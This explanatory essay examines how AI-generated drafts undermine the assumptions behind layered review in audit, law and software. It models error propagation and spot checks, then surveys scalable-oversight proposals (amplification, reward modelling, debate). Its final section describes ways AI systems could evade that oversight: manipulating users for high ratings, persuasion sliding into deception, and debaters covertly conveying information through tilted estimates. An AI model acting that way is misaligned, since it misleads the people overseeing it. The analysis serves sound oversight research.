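# How AI-generated work changes what each layer of supervisory review can infer

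## What each layer of review takes for granted

In layered review, two or more people, usually of rising seniority, check a piece of work in turn before anyone relies on it. Audit firms, law firms and many software teams work this way. Each reviewer checks only part of the work and assumes that the preparer or a lower reviewer has dealt with the rest.

Generative AI, software that produces text, figures or code on request, complicates that understanding. A reviewer may now receive a document that looks like a junior's finished work even though no junior read the sources or worked out the reasoning. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have proposed supervising strong AI systems through layers of checkers, some of them AI systems. Those proposals rely on some of the same assumptions about who has checked what. These assumptions are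 easiest to see in auditing, because its written standards specify who reviews whom.

### One test on its way up an audit team

Suppose a company reports that its customers owe it $30 million, and its auditors want to know whether the debts are real. A staff auditor, a year or two into the job, picks 40 invoices and checks each against the order, the shipping record and the bank statement that shows the later payment. The auditor records the results in a workpaper, which documents the tests done, evidence obtained and conclusions reached. Thirty-eight invoices match. For the other two, the goods left the warehouse a few days after year end. The staff auditor writes down the client's explanation that these are timing differences and concludes that the balance is fairly stated.

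The senior, who runs the staff's work from day to day, checks that the sample has the planned 40 items, that the total agrees with the ledger and that the references point to actual documents. The senior also opens the supporting documents for perhaps four of the invoices. Opening so few is reasonable if the senior explained the test, sat in the same room while the junior did it and has found the junior's earlier workpapers reliable.

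The manager reviews the work next, along with several other areas, and reads mainly for the reasoning, such as whether matching invoices to shipping records addresses the risk the team is worried about. A good manager would question the two late shipments, because goods that left after year end normally belong in the next year's sales, and two in forty could mean many more across the whole ledger. The manager does not add up the columns again or open the shipping records, because the senior has already done so. The partner, who signs the audit report, may see all of this work as one paragraph in a summary. Partners spend their time on the financial statements, the hard judgments and conversations with the manager, and do not read most of the file.

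The rules allow all of this. The main international standard, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)*, applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2022. The Philippine standard-setter, AASC, reprinted it in full as *Philippine Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* (2021). Under the standard, more experienced team members review the work of less experienced ones, and the partner "need not review all audit documentation". The partner must still review significant matters and significant judgments, read the financial statements and the audit report before dating the report, and determine, from the documents and discussions with the team, that the evidence supports the conclusions.

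The same text makes the depth of review depend on who did the work, and therefore on what the reviewer believes about that person. The reviewer may go through the workpapers in less detail if the same person tested the client's information system last year and little has changed. Less experienced people may need fuller instructions and more frequent contact. AASC suggests that supervision and review may have to be more formal for staff at a remote service centre, whom nobody on the main team sees working.

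American rules for auditors of listed companies are similar. Under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1201*, a reviewer evaluates whether team members performed and documented the work, whether the procedures met their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. The partner keeps primary responsibility however many people help, and must personally review enough documentation to determine, among other things, that the audit went as planned and that the significant judgments were appropriate. How closely to supervise depends on the company, the task, the risk of misstatement and each person's "knowledge, skill, and ability". When the lead auditor supervises a second firm that supervises a third, it takes the second firm's review into account in deciding how much review, "if any", to do itself. The rule therefore explicitly allows the lead auditor to rely on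 the second firm's review of the third firm's work.

### Why firms stack reviewers at all

Senior people's time is expensive, and review takes a lot of it. Audit managers spend more than half their time reviewing workpapers, according to *Research Summary 13* (Bamber and Ramsay, 2001), which summarises the pair's research for practising accountants. A partner who repeated every test would cost the client several times as much and have no time left for the judgments that need a partner.

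Firms also expect different ranks to catch different mistakes. A mechanical error is a mistake of execution, such as a wrong sum or a reference that does not match its source. A conceptual error is a mistake of judgment, such as choosing the wrong test, drawing a conclusion the evidence does not support, or accepting the two late shipments. Bamber and Ramsay report that the professional advice of the time was for seniors to concentrate on mechanical errors and managers on conceptual ones. But earlier research had found that both ranks often reviewed everything, and Bamber and Ramsay's own experiment, discussed later with the other audit experiments, did not support splitting the work.

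The split matters a good deal for AI-generated work, which can cite court cases that do not exist. Such a citation is a mechanical error by this definition, however grave the consequences, because it has no source to match. Under a strict division of labour, the people best placed to stop a bad filing are the least likely to look for mechanical errors. The risk is smaller where managers in fact read everything.

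Review also trains juniors. The international standard lists coaching and on-the-job training as part of supervision, and a junior who gets a workpaper back covered in questions learns what the next one should contain. The reviewer learns which juniors need watching and relies on that knowledge when reviewing later work more lightly.

### A legal brief and a code change

In a law firm the chain is usually shorter. Ken Crutchfield, a consultant to legal-technology startups and investors, wrote in 2026 for the legal news site Above the Law that a partner gives guidance, an associate writes, a senior associate goes over the draft and the partner reviews it in a supervisory role. The associate runs the citations through a service such as Shepard's or KeyCite, which show how later courts have treated a case. The partner reads for argument and strategy and assumes the cases exist. Crutchfield recounts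 a conference at which a speaker asked how many people had met partners who did not know their own passwords for the main legal research databases, and most had. This is weak evidence about partners in general, but it fits the division of labour, since a partner who cannot log in is not opening the cases.

Crutchfield argues that AI exposed an existing gap. When people wrote the drafts, the errors everyone missed were usually small, and the firm could correct them afterwards. An AI editing tool can change a quotation in a late version after the associate has checked it in an early one, so the associate's check, though genuine, no longer covers the text that goes to court.

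The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adopt in their own versions, set the supervisor's duty in general terms. The association's *Rule 5.1* (2019) requires a lawyer who directly supervises another to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other follows the professional rules, and requires partners to make reasonable efforts to see that the firm has measures to ensure this. Rule 5.3 covers paralegals and other nonlawyers. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires the supervising lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct is "compatible with the professional obligations of the lawyer". Neither rule requires a supervisor to open every cited case.

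What counts as reasonable supervision depends on the people involved, much as it does in auditing. Under the official comments in Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-505.1. Responsibilities of a partner or supervisory lawyer*, informal supervision is ordinarily enough in a small firm of experienced lawyers, though partners may not assume that everyone will inevitably comply. The Nebraska Judicial Branch comments on nonlawyers say that supervisors should allow for their lack of legal training and the fact that they are not subject to professional discipline. The State Bar of Arizona advises supervisors to review all the written work of the lawyers under them, "at least for a while". This fits the usual practice, in which supervisors read a newcomer's work in full until they trust the newcomer, and more lightly afterwards.

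Ranks are less formal in software teams. A developer proposes a change, automated tests run, a colleague reads the altered lines, and on many projects a maintainer gives final approval. The colleague typically checks whether the approach makes sense and whether anything looks dangerous. Few reviewers run the program or trace every function the change touches. Most rely on the author to have done that, and on the tests to catch much of what the author missed.

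### The five assumptions

All these habits rest on five assumptions: that the preparer consulted the sources, that the preparer understands the work, that visible quality reflects care, that people pass their doubts up, and that the layers do not all miss the same errors. None was ever wholly true of human juniors, some of whom have always ticked boxes without looking. Reviewers could tolerate this as long as it was uncommon or they knew whom to suspect.

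A senior who opens four of forty sets of documents and finds them in order concludes that the other 36 are in order as well. That inference depends on *the preparer having consulted the sources* for all forty sets in much the same way. An AI system can fill in forty rows of dates and tick marks from the client's ledger without anyone opening a shipping record. It may also extract the dates from scanned records, but then only software has processed the sources, and the senior has little feel for where such software goes wrong. The assumption still holds if the junior then opens all forty sets and compares them with the rows. Whether people check a filled-in row as closely as they would fill in an empty one is a separate question for experiments.

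A manager who reads a sensible paragraph about the late shipments infers that its author could defend it, and so often does not ask them to. This inference depends on *the preparer understanding the work*. A junior can now get the paragraph, including its reasons, from a language model without having worked out those reasons. Checking the sources does not solve this, because a junior can confirm forty dates without knowing why the year-end date matters. The junior will still understand the work if they worked out the answer first and used AI for the wording, or questioned the draft until it made sense. The manager can often find out which of these happened by asking a few questions face to face. Review is also meant to train the junior, but a manager's comments on a model's reasoning may teach them very little.

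A quick first look relies on the assumption that *visible quality reflects care*. The reviewer infers how carefully someone did the work from surface cues, which are visible features such as fluent prose or tidy formatting. This was reasonable when the same careful work produced both neat cross-references and correct sums, and a messy workpaper was a good reason to investigate further. With AI, a junior can produce a neat workpaper with almost no effort, whether or not the contents are sound. Audit firms had already weakened this cue by giving staff templates, checklists and model programs, so a reviewer who had stopped relying on clean layout loses little. The cue keeps some value where the junior has reworked an AI draft line by line, because the polish then reflects the junior's attention.

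When a workpaper raises no open points, the manager infers that the junior found nothing troubling. This assumes that *people pass their doubts up*, an assumption the rules support. The PCAOB makes every team member responsible for raising significant concerns about accounting or auditing issues, and the international standard calls for a team in which members can do so without fear of reprisal. But juniors can only pass up doubts that occur to them. A junior who opens the shipping records may notice that both late deliveries went to the same new customer, and mention it. If the junior instead forwards a generated summary, they have nothing to mention, and the summary may describe weak and well-supported points in the same tone. Doubts still reach senior reviewers when the junior does the checking in person, or when the software marks the items it could not match and the junior leaves those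 marks in.

The partner is reassured largely because a mistake would have had to get past three people. That reassurance is justified only if the layers do not all miss the same errors. Colleagues trained in one firm already share blind spots, and AI can add to them. If the junior drafts with a model and the senior checks with the same model, the check may well miss an error the model made in the draft. The junior may also not have checked anything, in which case mechanical errors reach people who have agreed not to look for them. The layers stay different if at least one reviewer checks the matter another way, for instance by asking the customers directly what they owe.

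### What the reviewer knows

Whether a broken assumption does harm depends partly on what the reviewer believes about the draft. A manager who knows that AI produced it can stop trusting it on the strength of the junior's past work, open more documents and ask more questions. The international standard already warns that inappropriate use of technological tools can lead to overreliance on the information they produce, and it allows firms to ban unapproved software or require testing before use. But the manager still doesn't know what the junior did with the draft afterwards, which is what the manager most needs to find out. Experiments in which people are told "AI wrote this" apply only to cases where the reviewer knows that AI produced the draft.

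In other cases the reviewer doesn't know that the work was generated. The manager then reads a generated workpaper as lightly as the junior's own work had justified, which isn't careless by the ordinary standards of the job. Ignorance is only a partial defence for a supervising lawyer. Under Rule 5.1, a supervisor is responsible for another lawyer's violation if they ordered it, ratified it, or knew of it in time to act and didn't. According to the comments that the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes, a subordinate's misconduct can also reveal a failure of supervision even if the supervisor knew nothing about it.

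In the remaining case, the reviewer wrongly believes that the junior verified the draft. Disclosing the use of AI does not help, because the reviewer may already know about it and still be wrong about the checking. The false belief can come from a tick in a column, a line reading "agreed to source" or a junior's yes. It gives the reviewer a reason to look less closely than they would at a draft everyone knows is unchecked. Later reviewers can pick up the same belief, since the senior signs on the strength of the junior's tick and the manager on the strength of the senior's signature. Under the text that AASC adopted, these sign-offs count as evidence that the team reviewed the working papers. The file can therefore reach the partner with three sets of initials even though nobody has opened the shipping records.

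## Probability models of what a reviewer can infer

A manager who reads a neat workpaper and a senior who opens four of forty invoices both draw conclusions about work they did not see being done. Simple probability models show how strong those conclusions are and which ones weaken when AI writes the draft. The numbers below are illustrative unless a source is named.

### What polish is worth as evidence

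Suppose 80 of every 100 workpapers that reach a manager are careful and 20 are careless. Careful workpapers look polished 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. So 72 careful workpapers and 6 careless ones look polished, and a manager can be 92% sure (72 out of 78) that a polished one is careful. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. In terms of odds, a workpaper is 4 to 1 likely to be careful before the manager sees it. Polish is three times as common in careful work, so seeing it multiplies those odds by three, to 12 to 1.

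Now suppose that with AI, 95% of workpapers look polished whether or not anyone took care. Polish is then no longer evidence of care, so seeing it leaves the odds at 4 to 1, and the manager should be 80% sure that the work was careful. A manager who hasn't noticed the change still feels 92% sure and expects one polished workpaper in 13 to be careless, when the true figure is one in five.

The manager also loses a useful warning sign. At the old rates, 14 of the 20 careless workpapers looked messy, so a manager short of time could read the messy ones closely and find most of the careless work. With AI, only one of the 20 looks messy.

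Economists call a cue like polish a signal. It is informative as long as able or careful people can produce it more easily than everyone else. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, apply this idea to job applications, which AI lets anyone tailor with almost no effort. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models professors and their research assistants, and calls getting polished output from AI with little thought "effort laundering." Polish could even count slightly against a piece of work. If only careless juniors use AI, polish might appear in 95% of careless work and 90% of careful work. A reviewer who sees polish would then lower the probability that the work is careful from about 80% to 79%, which is too small a drop to justify treating good prose as a warning sign.

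These calculations assume that 80% of the work is careful, but AI could raise or lower that share. Juniors who save time on formatting might spend it on the sources, or they might skip the sources as well. The manager can also look for a cue that careless juniors still can't fake. If careful juniors can explain the two late shipments in person 90% of the time and careless ones 30%, a good answer brings the manager back to 92%. Treating fluent prose, tidy layout and complete cross-references as three independent cues of the old strength would raise the odds of careful work to 108 to 1, but this would be a mistake because one AI tool can produce all three at once.

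### Errors on their way up the chain

The next model tracks errors through the layers of review. The share of items still wrong at the end is the draft's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that each person misses. A junior working by hand gets 20 items in 100 wrong and catches 14 of those errors before handing the work up, leaving six. The first reviewer catches half of them and the second catches half of what is left, so 1.5 errors per 100 items remain after both reviews.

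An AI system drafts the same work with 10 errors. The junior barely checks it and catches one, so nine errors reach the same two reviewers, who leave 2.25. That is 50% more than remained in the human draft, although the AI draft started with half as many. If the reviewers also check less carefully, so that each catches only 30% of the errors that reach them, 4.4 remain.

| Draft | Errors per 100 items | Junior catches | Each reviewer catches | Errors left |
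|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 | 70% | 50% | 1.5 |
| AI, attentive junior | 10 | 70% | 50% | 0.75 |
| AI, inattentive junior | 10 | 10% | 50% | 2.25 |
| AI, inattentive junior, relaxed reviewers | 10 | 10% | 30% | 4.4 |
| Better AI, everyone still relaxed | 2 | 10% | 30% | 0.9 |

Under the relaxed conditions, 44% of the AI's errors survive (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7). The AI chain therefore leaves fewer errors than the old one once the AI's own error rate falls below about 3.4%, and below 1.5% it would do so with no checking at all. At 2%, it leaves 0.9 errors per 100 items. So a firm with an accurate enough AI drafter can produce better final work despite weaker review. If the junior paid enough attention to catch 70% of errors instead of 10%, two thirds of the remaining errors would be removed, whatever the reviewers' catch rates.

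The 3.4% threshold is calculated as if every error were equally harmful. If a released AI error does twice as much harm as a human one, perhaps because it is an invented court case, the threshold drops to 1.7%. The total number of errors also depends on the volume of work. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by 50%. In the last row of the table, the firm releases more errors in total than before once it produces more than about 1.7 times as much work.

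The assumption that catch rates stay constant while the AI improves is more doubtful. *Flow-by-Flow* cites earlier research in which human inspectors missed a disproportionate share of rare targets. If the AI's error rate falls to 3.4% and the reviewers, who now seldom see an error, catch only 20% each, about 2 errors per 100 items get through review and the old chain is better again. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Workload can have a similar effect. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, a rise in risky drafts makes reviewers' time scarcer, so they pass more medium-risk drafts unread.

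### A checker who decides how long to look

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) drops the fixed catch rate and lets the checker choose how long to spend. The checker searches steadily and takes 5 minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Fixing it takes another 10 minutes, while an error that gets out takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later. Under these assumptions, more checking stops being worthwhile once the chance that the draft still contains an error falls to 0.85%, which is the 5 minutes of searching divided by the 590 minutes saved by catching the error.

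The checker should then spend about 12 minutes on a draft with a 10% chance of error and less than a minute on one with a 1% chance. Both drafts end up with a 0.85% chance of a hidden error. Better AI saves the checker time but doesn't change the final error rate until the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85%. Below that, checking stops and further improvements in the AI lower the final error rate. In the fixed-rate chain, by contrast, every improvement in the draft lowers the final error rate. Lijo's version also shows that less checking is not by itself a sign of neglect, since a sensible person may check less as AI improves.

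Wrong beliefs about the error rate do more damage. Suppose the true error rate is 10% but the checker believes it is 1%. The checker stops after less than a minute and lets through an error in 8.5% of drafts, ten times as many as a well-informed checker would. A manager who wrongly believes that the junior verified an AI draft makes the same kind of mistake.

These exact figures depend on the steady-search assumption. Lijo found that with other patterns of search, the final error rate no longer stays constant, but overtrusting checkers were still neither slower nor more accurate in any of 12 comparisons. Lijo also ran a small test with an AI reviewer. When the instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, none of the briefs kept an error. When they understated the rate tenfold, the reviewer skipped seven more of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs kept an error. The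 test is not direct evidence about people, and the AI reviewer did not behave quite as the model implies, because it switched abruptly between checking nearly everything and checking almost nothing.

Human workers might switch abruptly as well. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who choose whether to do a task themselves, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Two workers with almost the same skill at spotting errors can make opposite choices, even though both are rational and unbiased. A team with an average catch rate of 40% could therefore have half its juniors checking carefully and the other half hardly looking, and a manager who knows only the average can't tell whose work needs reading.

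### Reviewers who miss the same errors

The chain also treats each reviewer's misses as unrelated to everyone else's. Suppose two reviewers each miss half of all errors. If their misses are independent, both miss a given error 25% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, both miss it 40% of the time. Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer misses 50, and the second catches 10 of those instead of 25. In general, two reviewers with the same miss rate *m* and correlation *r* both miss an error with probability *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*), which here is 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.40.

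Correlation between reviewers' misses raises their joint miss rate proportionally more when the reviewers are good. Two people who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 6.4% if the correlation were 0.6.

Reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never talk to each other or share any training. Software reliability researchers ran into this problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail at different times. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits Eckhardt and Lee with the explanation that some inputs are harder than others for every team, so the versions tend to fail together, and they do so more often the more difficulty varies. The same applies to review. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of easy errors and 90% of hard ones, and half of all errors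 are easy and half are hard. Each reviewer misses half of the errors overall, but two reviewers both miss 41%. Adding a third similar reviewer lowers this only to 36.5%, compared with 12.5% if the three reviewers' misses were independent.

Shared tools and copying have the same effect on how often two judgments are both wrong. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) models AI agents that, with a fixed probability, are all right or all wrong together on a task, and otherwise err independently. If two agents are each wrong half the time and that probability is 60%, both are wrong 40% of the time. The model also includes reviewers who see an earlier judgment and copy it. If the second reviewer adopts the first one's verdict 60% of the time, the pair again misses 40%. Hiding the first verdict prevents copying but does nothing about hard errors or a shared AI model.

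Correlation can also work in a firm's favour. Suppose half the errors are mechanical and half conceptual. The senior misses 10% of the mechanical errors and 90% of the conceptual ones, and the manager does the reverse. Each misses half of all errors, but together they miss only 9%. This is the strongest argument for the old advice that ranks should look for different things, but it depends on each person covering their own half. If the senior also starts looking mainly for conceptual errors, the pair misses 81% of the mechanical ones.

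Human colleagues shared blind spots before AI, so correlated errors do not necessarily count against AI drafts. If the correlation is equally strong in both chains, it raises both final error rates in the same proportion and leaves the comparison unchanged. The comparison would shift against AI drafts if AI increased the correlation, for instance because the junior drafts and the senior checks with the same model.

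### What a clean spot check shows

Suppose a partner checks 5 of the 40 citations in a brief, chosen at random. If one citation is fabricated, the partner has a 12.5% chance of finding it. If four are, the chance of finding at least one is about 43%, because the probability of drawing five genuine citations is 36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36, or about 57%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, the partner would have to check 21 citations. To have the same chance of finding a single fabrication, the partner would have to check 38.

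If all five are genuine, the partner has good evidence that most of the 40 are not fabricated, but only weak evidence about smaller numbers of fabrications. If 18 of the 40 were fabricated, a sample of five would include none of them only 4% of the time, so the partner can rule out 18 fabrications at the usual 95% confidence level, but not 17.

After *k* clean checks in a long run of work from one source, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*k*. In the earlier example, checking stopped being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts were wrong. Lijo calculates that showing the error rate is below that level would take 352 checks with no errors found. The result would apply only to that kind of task, and a new version of the AI system would arguably need a new count.

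The senior who opened four of the forty invoices was trying to find out whether the junior had done the work, more than to estimate an error rate. Spot checks used to be good at that. If, as before, 80% of juniors are careful and leave no errors, and a careless junior working by hand gets half of 40 items wrong, five random items from the careless junior's work will all be right only 2.4% of the time. A clean sample then raises the senior's belief that the junior was careful from 80% to over 99%. If the careless junior instead forwards an AI draft with four errors, the sample comes up clean 57% of the time, and the senior's belief rises only to about 87%. An unchecked AI draft may be mostly right, and the better it is, the less a few correct items reveal about whether anyone checked the rest.

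These figures assume that the partner chooses citations at random and recognises a problem on opening the source. A fabricated case is easy to recognise because there is no source to open, but a real case that doesn't support the point is harder. If there is one such case among the 40 citations and the partner would notice the problem only half the time, five checks have a 6% chance of catching it. A partner who picks the five best-known cases will probably learn nothing. If the fabrication is among the ten most obscure cases, a partner who checks five of those has a 50% chance of catching it. Where software can confirm that all 40 cases exist, the partner can use the sample only to check whether the cases support the argument.

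### Why a reviewer may rationally rely on another layer

In the models so far, adding a reviewer never does harm. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985 discussion paper; 1986 journal article) examines the drawbacks of an extra layer. In its hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher one both approve it. If each approves a given project with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *p*². The paper compares this with a "polyarchy", in which either of two firms can accept the project alone, so the probability of acceptance is *p*(2 − *p*).

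If each reviewer approves 80% of sound work and 30% of faulty work, a two-layer hierarchy lets through 64% of the sound work and 9% of the faulty work. The polyarchy lets through 96% of the sound work and 51% of the faulty work. Hierarchies therefore accept less faulty work but reject more sound work. The model overstates the harm of an extra layer of review because it treats rejection as final, whereas a manager who wrongly sends back a workpaper mostly just delays the team.

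Whether the second layer is worth the sound drafts it rejects depends on how good the incoming work is. If 80 of every 100 drafts are sound, it rejects about three sound drafts for every faulty one it stops. If 98 are sound, it rejects about 37. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that the best number of layers falls when the pool of projects improves or each evaluation costs more. A firm with a very accurate AI drafter therefore has a reasonable argument for cutting a layer, provided that it knows how accurate the drafter is and that mistakes are not ruinous.

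In the 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz then let the bureaus set their own standards. Each bureau in the hierarchy screens more loosely than a firm in the polyarchy would, because the lower bureau knows that someone will recheck its approvals and the higher one knows that someone has already screened everything it receives. They add that the hierarchy may then no longer reject more bad projects than the polyarchy. The looser standard is the best one for the organisation as a whole as long as both bureaus screen. If the lower layer starts forwarding AI drafts unread and the higher layer doesn't know, the higher layer keeps a standard that made sense only when the lower layer was screening. In the example above, faulty approvals rise from 9% to 30%.

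People may also check less than is best for the organisation, because they bear the effort themselves and share the benefit. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team in which everyone is penalised if an error gets through and each person decides how hard to look. The more checkers there are, the more errors each one misses. Whether the team improves depends on how steeply the effort of extra care rises. Lijo's steady search, in which every halving of the miss rate takes the same number of extra minutes, is exactly the borderline case, so by Cheng's condition the chance that everyone misses the error is the same however many people check. Someone who would miss 25% of errors alone misses 50% when paired with an equal, and the pair still misses 25%.

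The order of work also matters. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* studies systems whose reliability depends on the total effort of two people. If one acts first and the other can see how much the first has done, the system is at most as reliable as when they act at the same time. If the person with less at stake goes first, they do nothing and leave the work to the other. A junior preparing a file for a partner to sign is in roughly that position. In Varian's model, the second person sees the gap and fills it, but an AI draft can hide the gap from the partner, so the junior and the partner may each leave the work to the other.

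How far this applies to real organisations is disputed. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site that keeps adding guards. The results supported two of the three ways the political scientist Scott Sagan had argued extra guards can reduce security. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that such effects occur at some nuclear plants, but argues that they show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit. A model based on penalties and review time also leaves out the licences and reputations that reviewers in law and auditing have to protect, and the pride many take in their work.

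Reviewers have less incentive to check carefully as drafts improve. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study people whose pay depends on whether the final output is right. When the AI errs in one draft out of ten, checking can change the outcome one time in ten. If the error rate falls to one in a hundred, the reward for a correct result has to be about ten times as large to get the same effort. Yin and colleagues prove that under any pay rule based only on accuracy, including one with random spot checks, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as AI errors become rare. This extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to Wharton's summary of that work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps people engaged.

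As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of the drafts and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them. The incentive to check then depends on how many errors the firm plants, even if the AI rarely makes its own. Reviewers must not be able to tell the planted errors from real ones, and in a law or audit firm someone would have to remove every planted error before the work reached a court or a client.

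## Proposals to supervise AI through layers of AI-assisted review

An audit partner who doubts the invoice test can have someone go through all forty sets of documents. AI alignment researchers are preparing for AI work that no person could check this way, even with unlimited time.

Supervision is already difficult during training, because developers improve an AI system by showing it good answers or rewarding the ones it gives, and someone has to recognise which answers are good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that people can judge some results they could not produce themselves, but other results may contain flaws too subtle for them to notice. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a city's transit system. Nobody can take in everything that matters, and it takes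 about ten years to see how a design turns out. Rewarding a quicker measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, could teach the AI to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. Three proposals from 2018 use AI systems to help people do this. In recursive oversight, systems that people have already checked help check additional or stronger ones, layer by layer.

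### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into subquestions and gives these to copies of the current AI model. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question, and developers train the model to produce that answer by itself. At first the model answers at random, so the person is in effect working alone. After each round of training, the improved model answers the next round's subquestions, so the person can take on slightly harder questions.

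Christiano and colleagues sketch how someone might split up a comparison of two transit designs. A shortened version looks like this:

- Which design would be more useful?
  - Which groups of riders would each serve badly?
  - How many people would use each?
    - How many people use public transport now?
- Which would cost less overall?
  - What did comparable projects cost to build?
  - How much disruption would construction cause?
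- What could go wrong with each?

Suppose the city's passenger count records a journey with one change as two journeys. The copy of the model that is asked about current use should notice the double counting and correct for it. One level up, a person uses the corrected figure to forecast ridership. A second model, trained to imitate how people split questions and combine answers, can do this instead to save time. The person at the top sees three short answers, about usefulness, cost and risk, and decides how to weigh them. That person sees the passenger count only if they ask about it, and nobody routinely rechecks the correction.

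Developers build only one level of the tree in each round of training, because the model has already learned to answer the lower questions directly. Christiano and colleagues hope the finished model will approximate the work of an enormous team of copies of the person. But it may reach its answers by a quite different route, so they don't come with workpapers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the person, with the model's help, also periodically inspects the model itself during training.

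### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that judging a result is often easier than producing it. In their proposal, a person gives feedback on an AI agent's results, a "reward model" learns to predict that feedback, and the agent learns to produce results that the reward model scores highly. When the results become too complicated for the person to judge alone, agents trained earlier on narrower tasks help.

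Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. A person would take far too long to read every draft, so a helper summarises the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop. The person has already trained the helper by scoring similar reports, and now uses its reports to score the novel. In the same way, one agent would design the transit system, helpers would report on ridership, cost and risk, and the person would score the design.

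The reports have to cover everything that matters. If no helper looks at night services, the designing agent can cut them to save money without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to assess and another look for omissions. With more layers, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to the helpers.

### Debate

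In debate, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, but both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say needs testing in each setting.

Suppose one debater recommends the first transit design because more people would use it. The other replies that the forecast is too high. The first debater cites the city's passenger count, and the second answers that the count records every transfer as a new journey. The judge then only has to look up how the city defines a journey. The judge has followed one line of argument and trusts the rest, assuming that the second debater would have attacked a weaker point if there had been one.

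Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge capable only of fairly quick checks could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even one that would take exponentially long to solve. The judge may also need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a version in which one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a single faulty step. For a calculation with about a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, most of which identify the step the second debater picked. Both results assume debaters of unlimited ability, who can always find the faulty step.

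### How trust passes from one layer to the next

Leike and colleagues compare the reasoning behind recursive reward modelling to a proof by induction. People can judge the first system unaided. If system *n* is trustworthy, and its help is enough for people to judge system *n* + 1, they can train system *n* + 1 to be trustworthy as well. Repeating this step lets people train trustworthy systems that nobody could judge directly.

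An honest system *n* may still be too weak to help, or may report on the wrong things. Good judging doesn't guarantee good training either, since an agent can behave badly even when its reward is correct. Unlike certainty in a mathematical proof, trustworthiness comes in degrees and can decline from one layer to the next. Suppose each answer depends on three answers from the layer below, all three must be right, and 1% of the answers at the bottom are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 3% are wrong one layer up, 9% two layers up and 24% three layers up.

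Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would accumulate like this. They suggest using several agents together, or training agents to look for mistakes. If only two of the three answers had to be correct, an error rate of 1% would fall to about 0.03% one layer up. This calculation again assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one model may well make the same errors.

### Which of the five assumptions remain

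Instead of relying on a human preparer who consulted the sources and understands the work, the three proposals try to let people ask about any part of it, down to a question small enough for someone to check. The source used for that check must still be genuine. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin, and in the transit debate the judge needs the city's own definition, not a debater's summary of it. Although nobody has to understand the whole, people do have to understand the small questions and how the answers fit together. That could be hard when the evidence consists of many weak clues, or when an argument uses concepts the judge doesn't know.

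They also can't assume that visible quality reflects care, because training rewards whatever persuades the person judging. Irving and colleagues concede that training an AI to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive, and they rely on the opponent to expose misleading statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even in an honest debate that ends in the right verdict, a debater can tilt its estimates too slightly to risk losing, and so convey information about something the debate isn't meant to settle. The amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the transit debate, a debater could win with true examples chosen to make one contractor look bad.

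Amplification and recursive reward modelling still depend on honest reporting. If a helper notices an error such as double counting but doesn't report it, the person above has no reason to ask about it. Debate tries to get honest reports by giving each debater a reason to raise any doubt that would damage its opponent's case. Unlike a junior's silence, a debater's silence is therefore evidence that it found nothing worth attacking. But it is good evidence that the work is sound only if the debater could have found a flaw.

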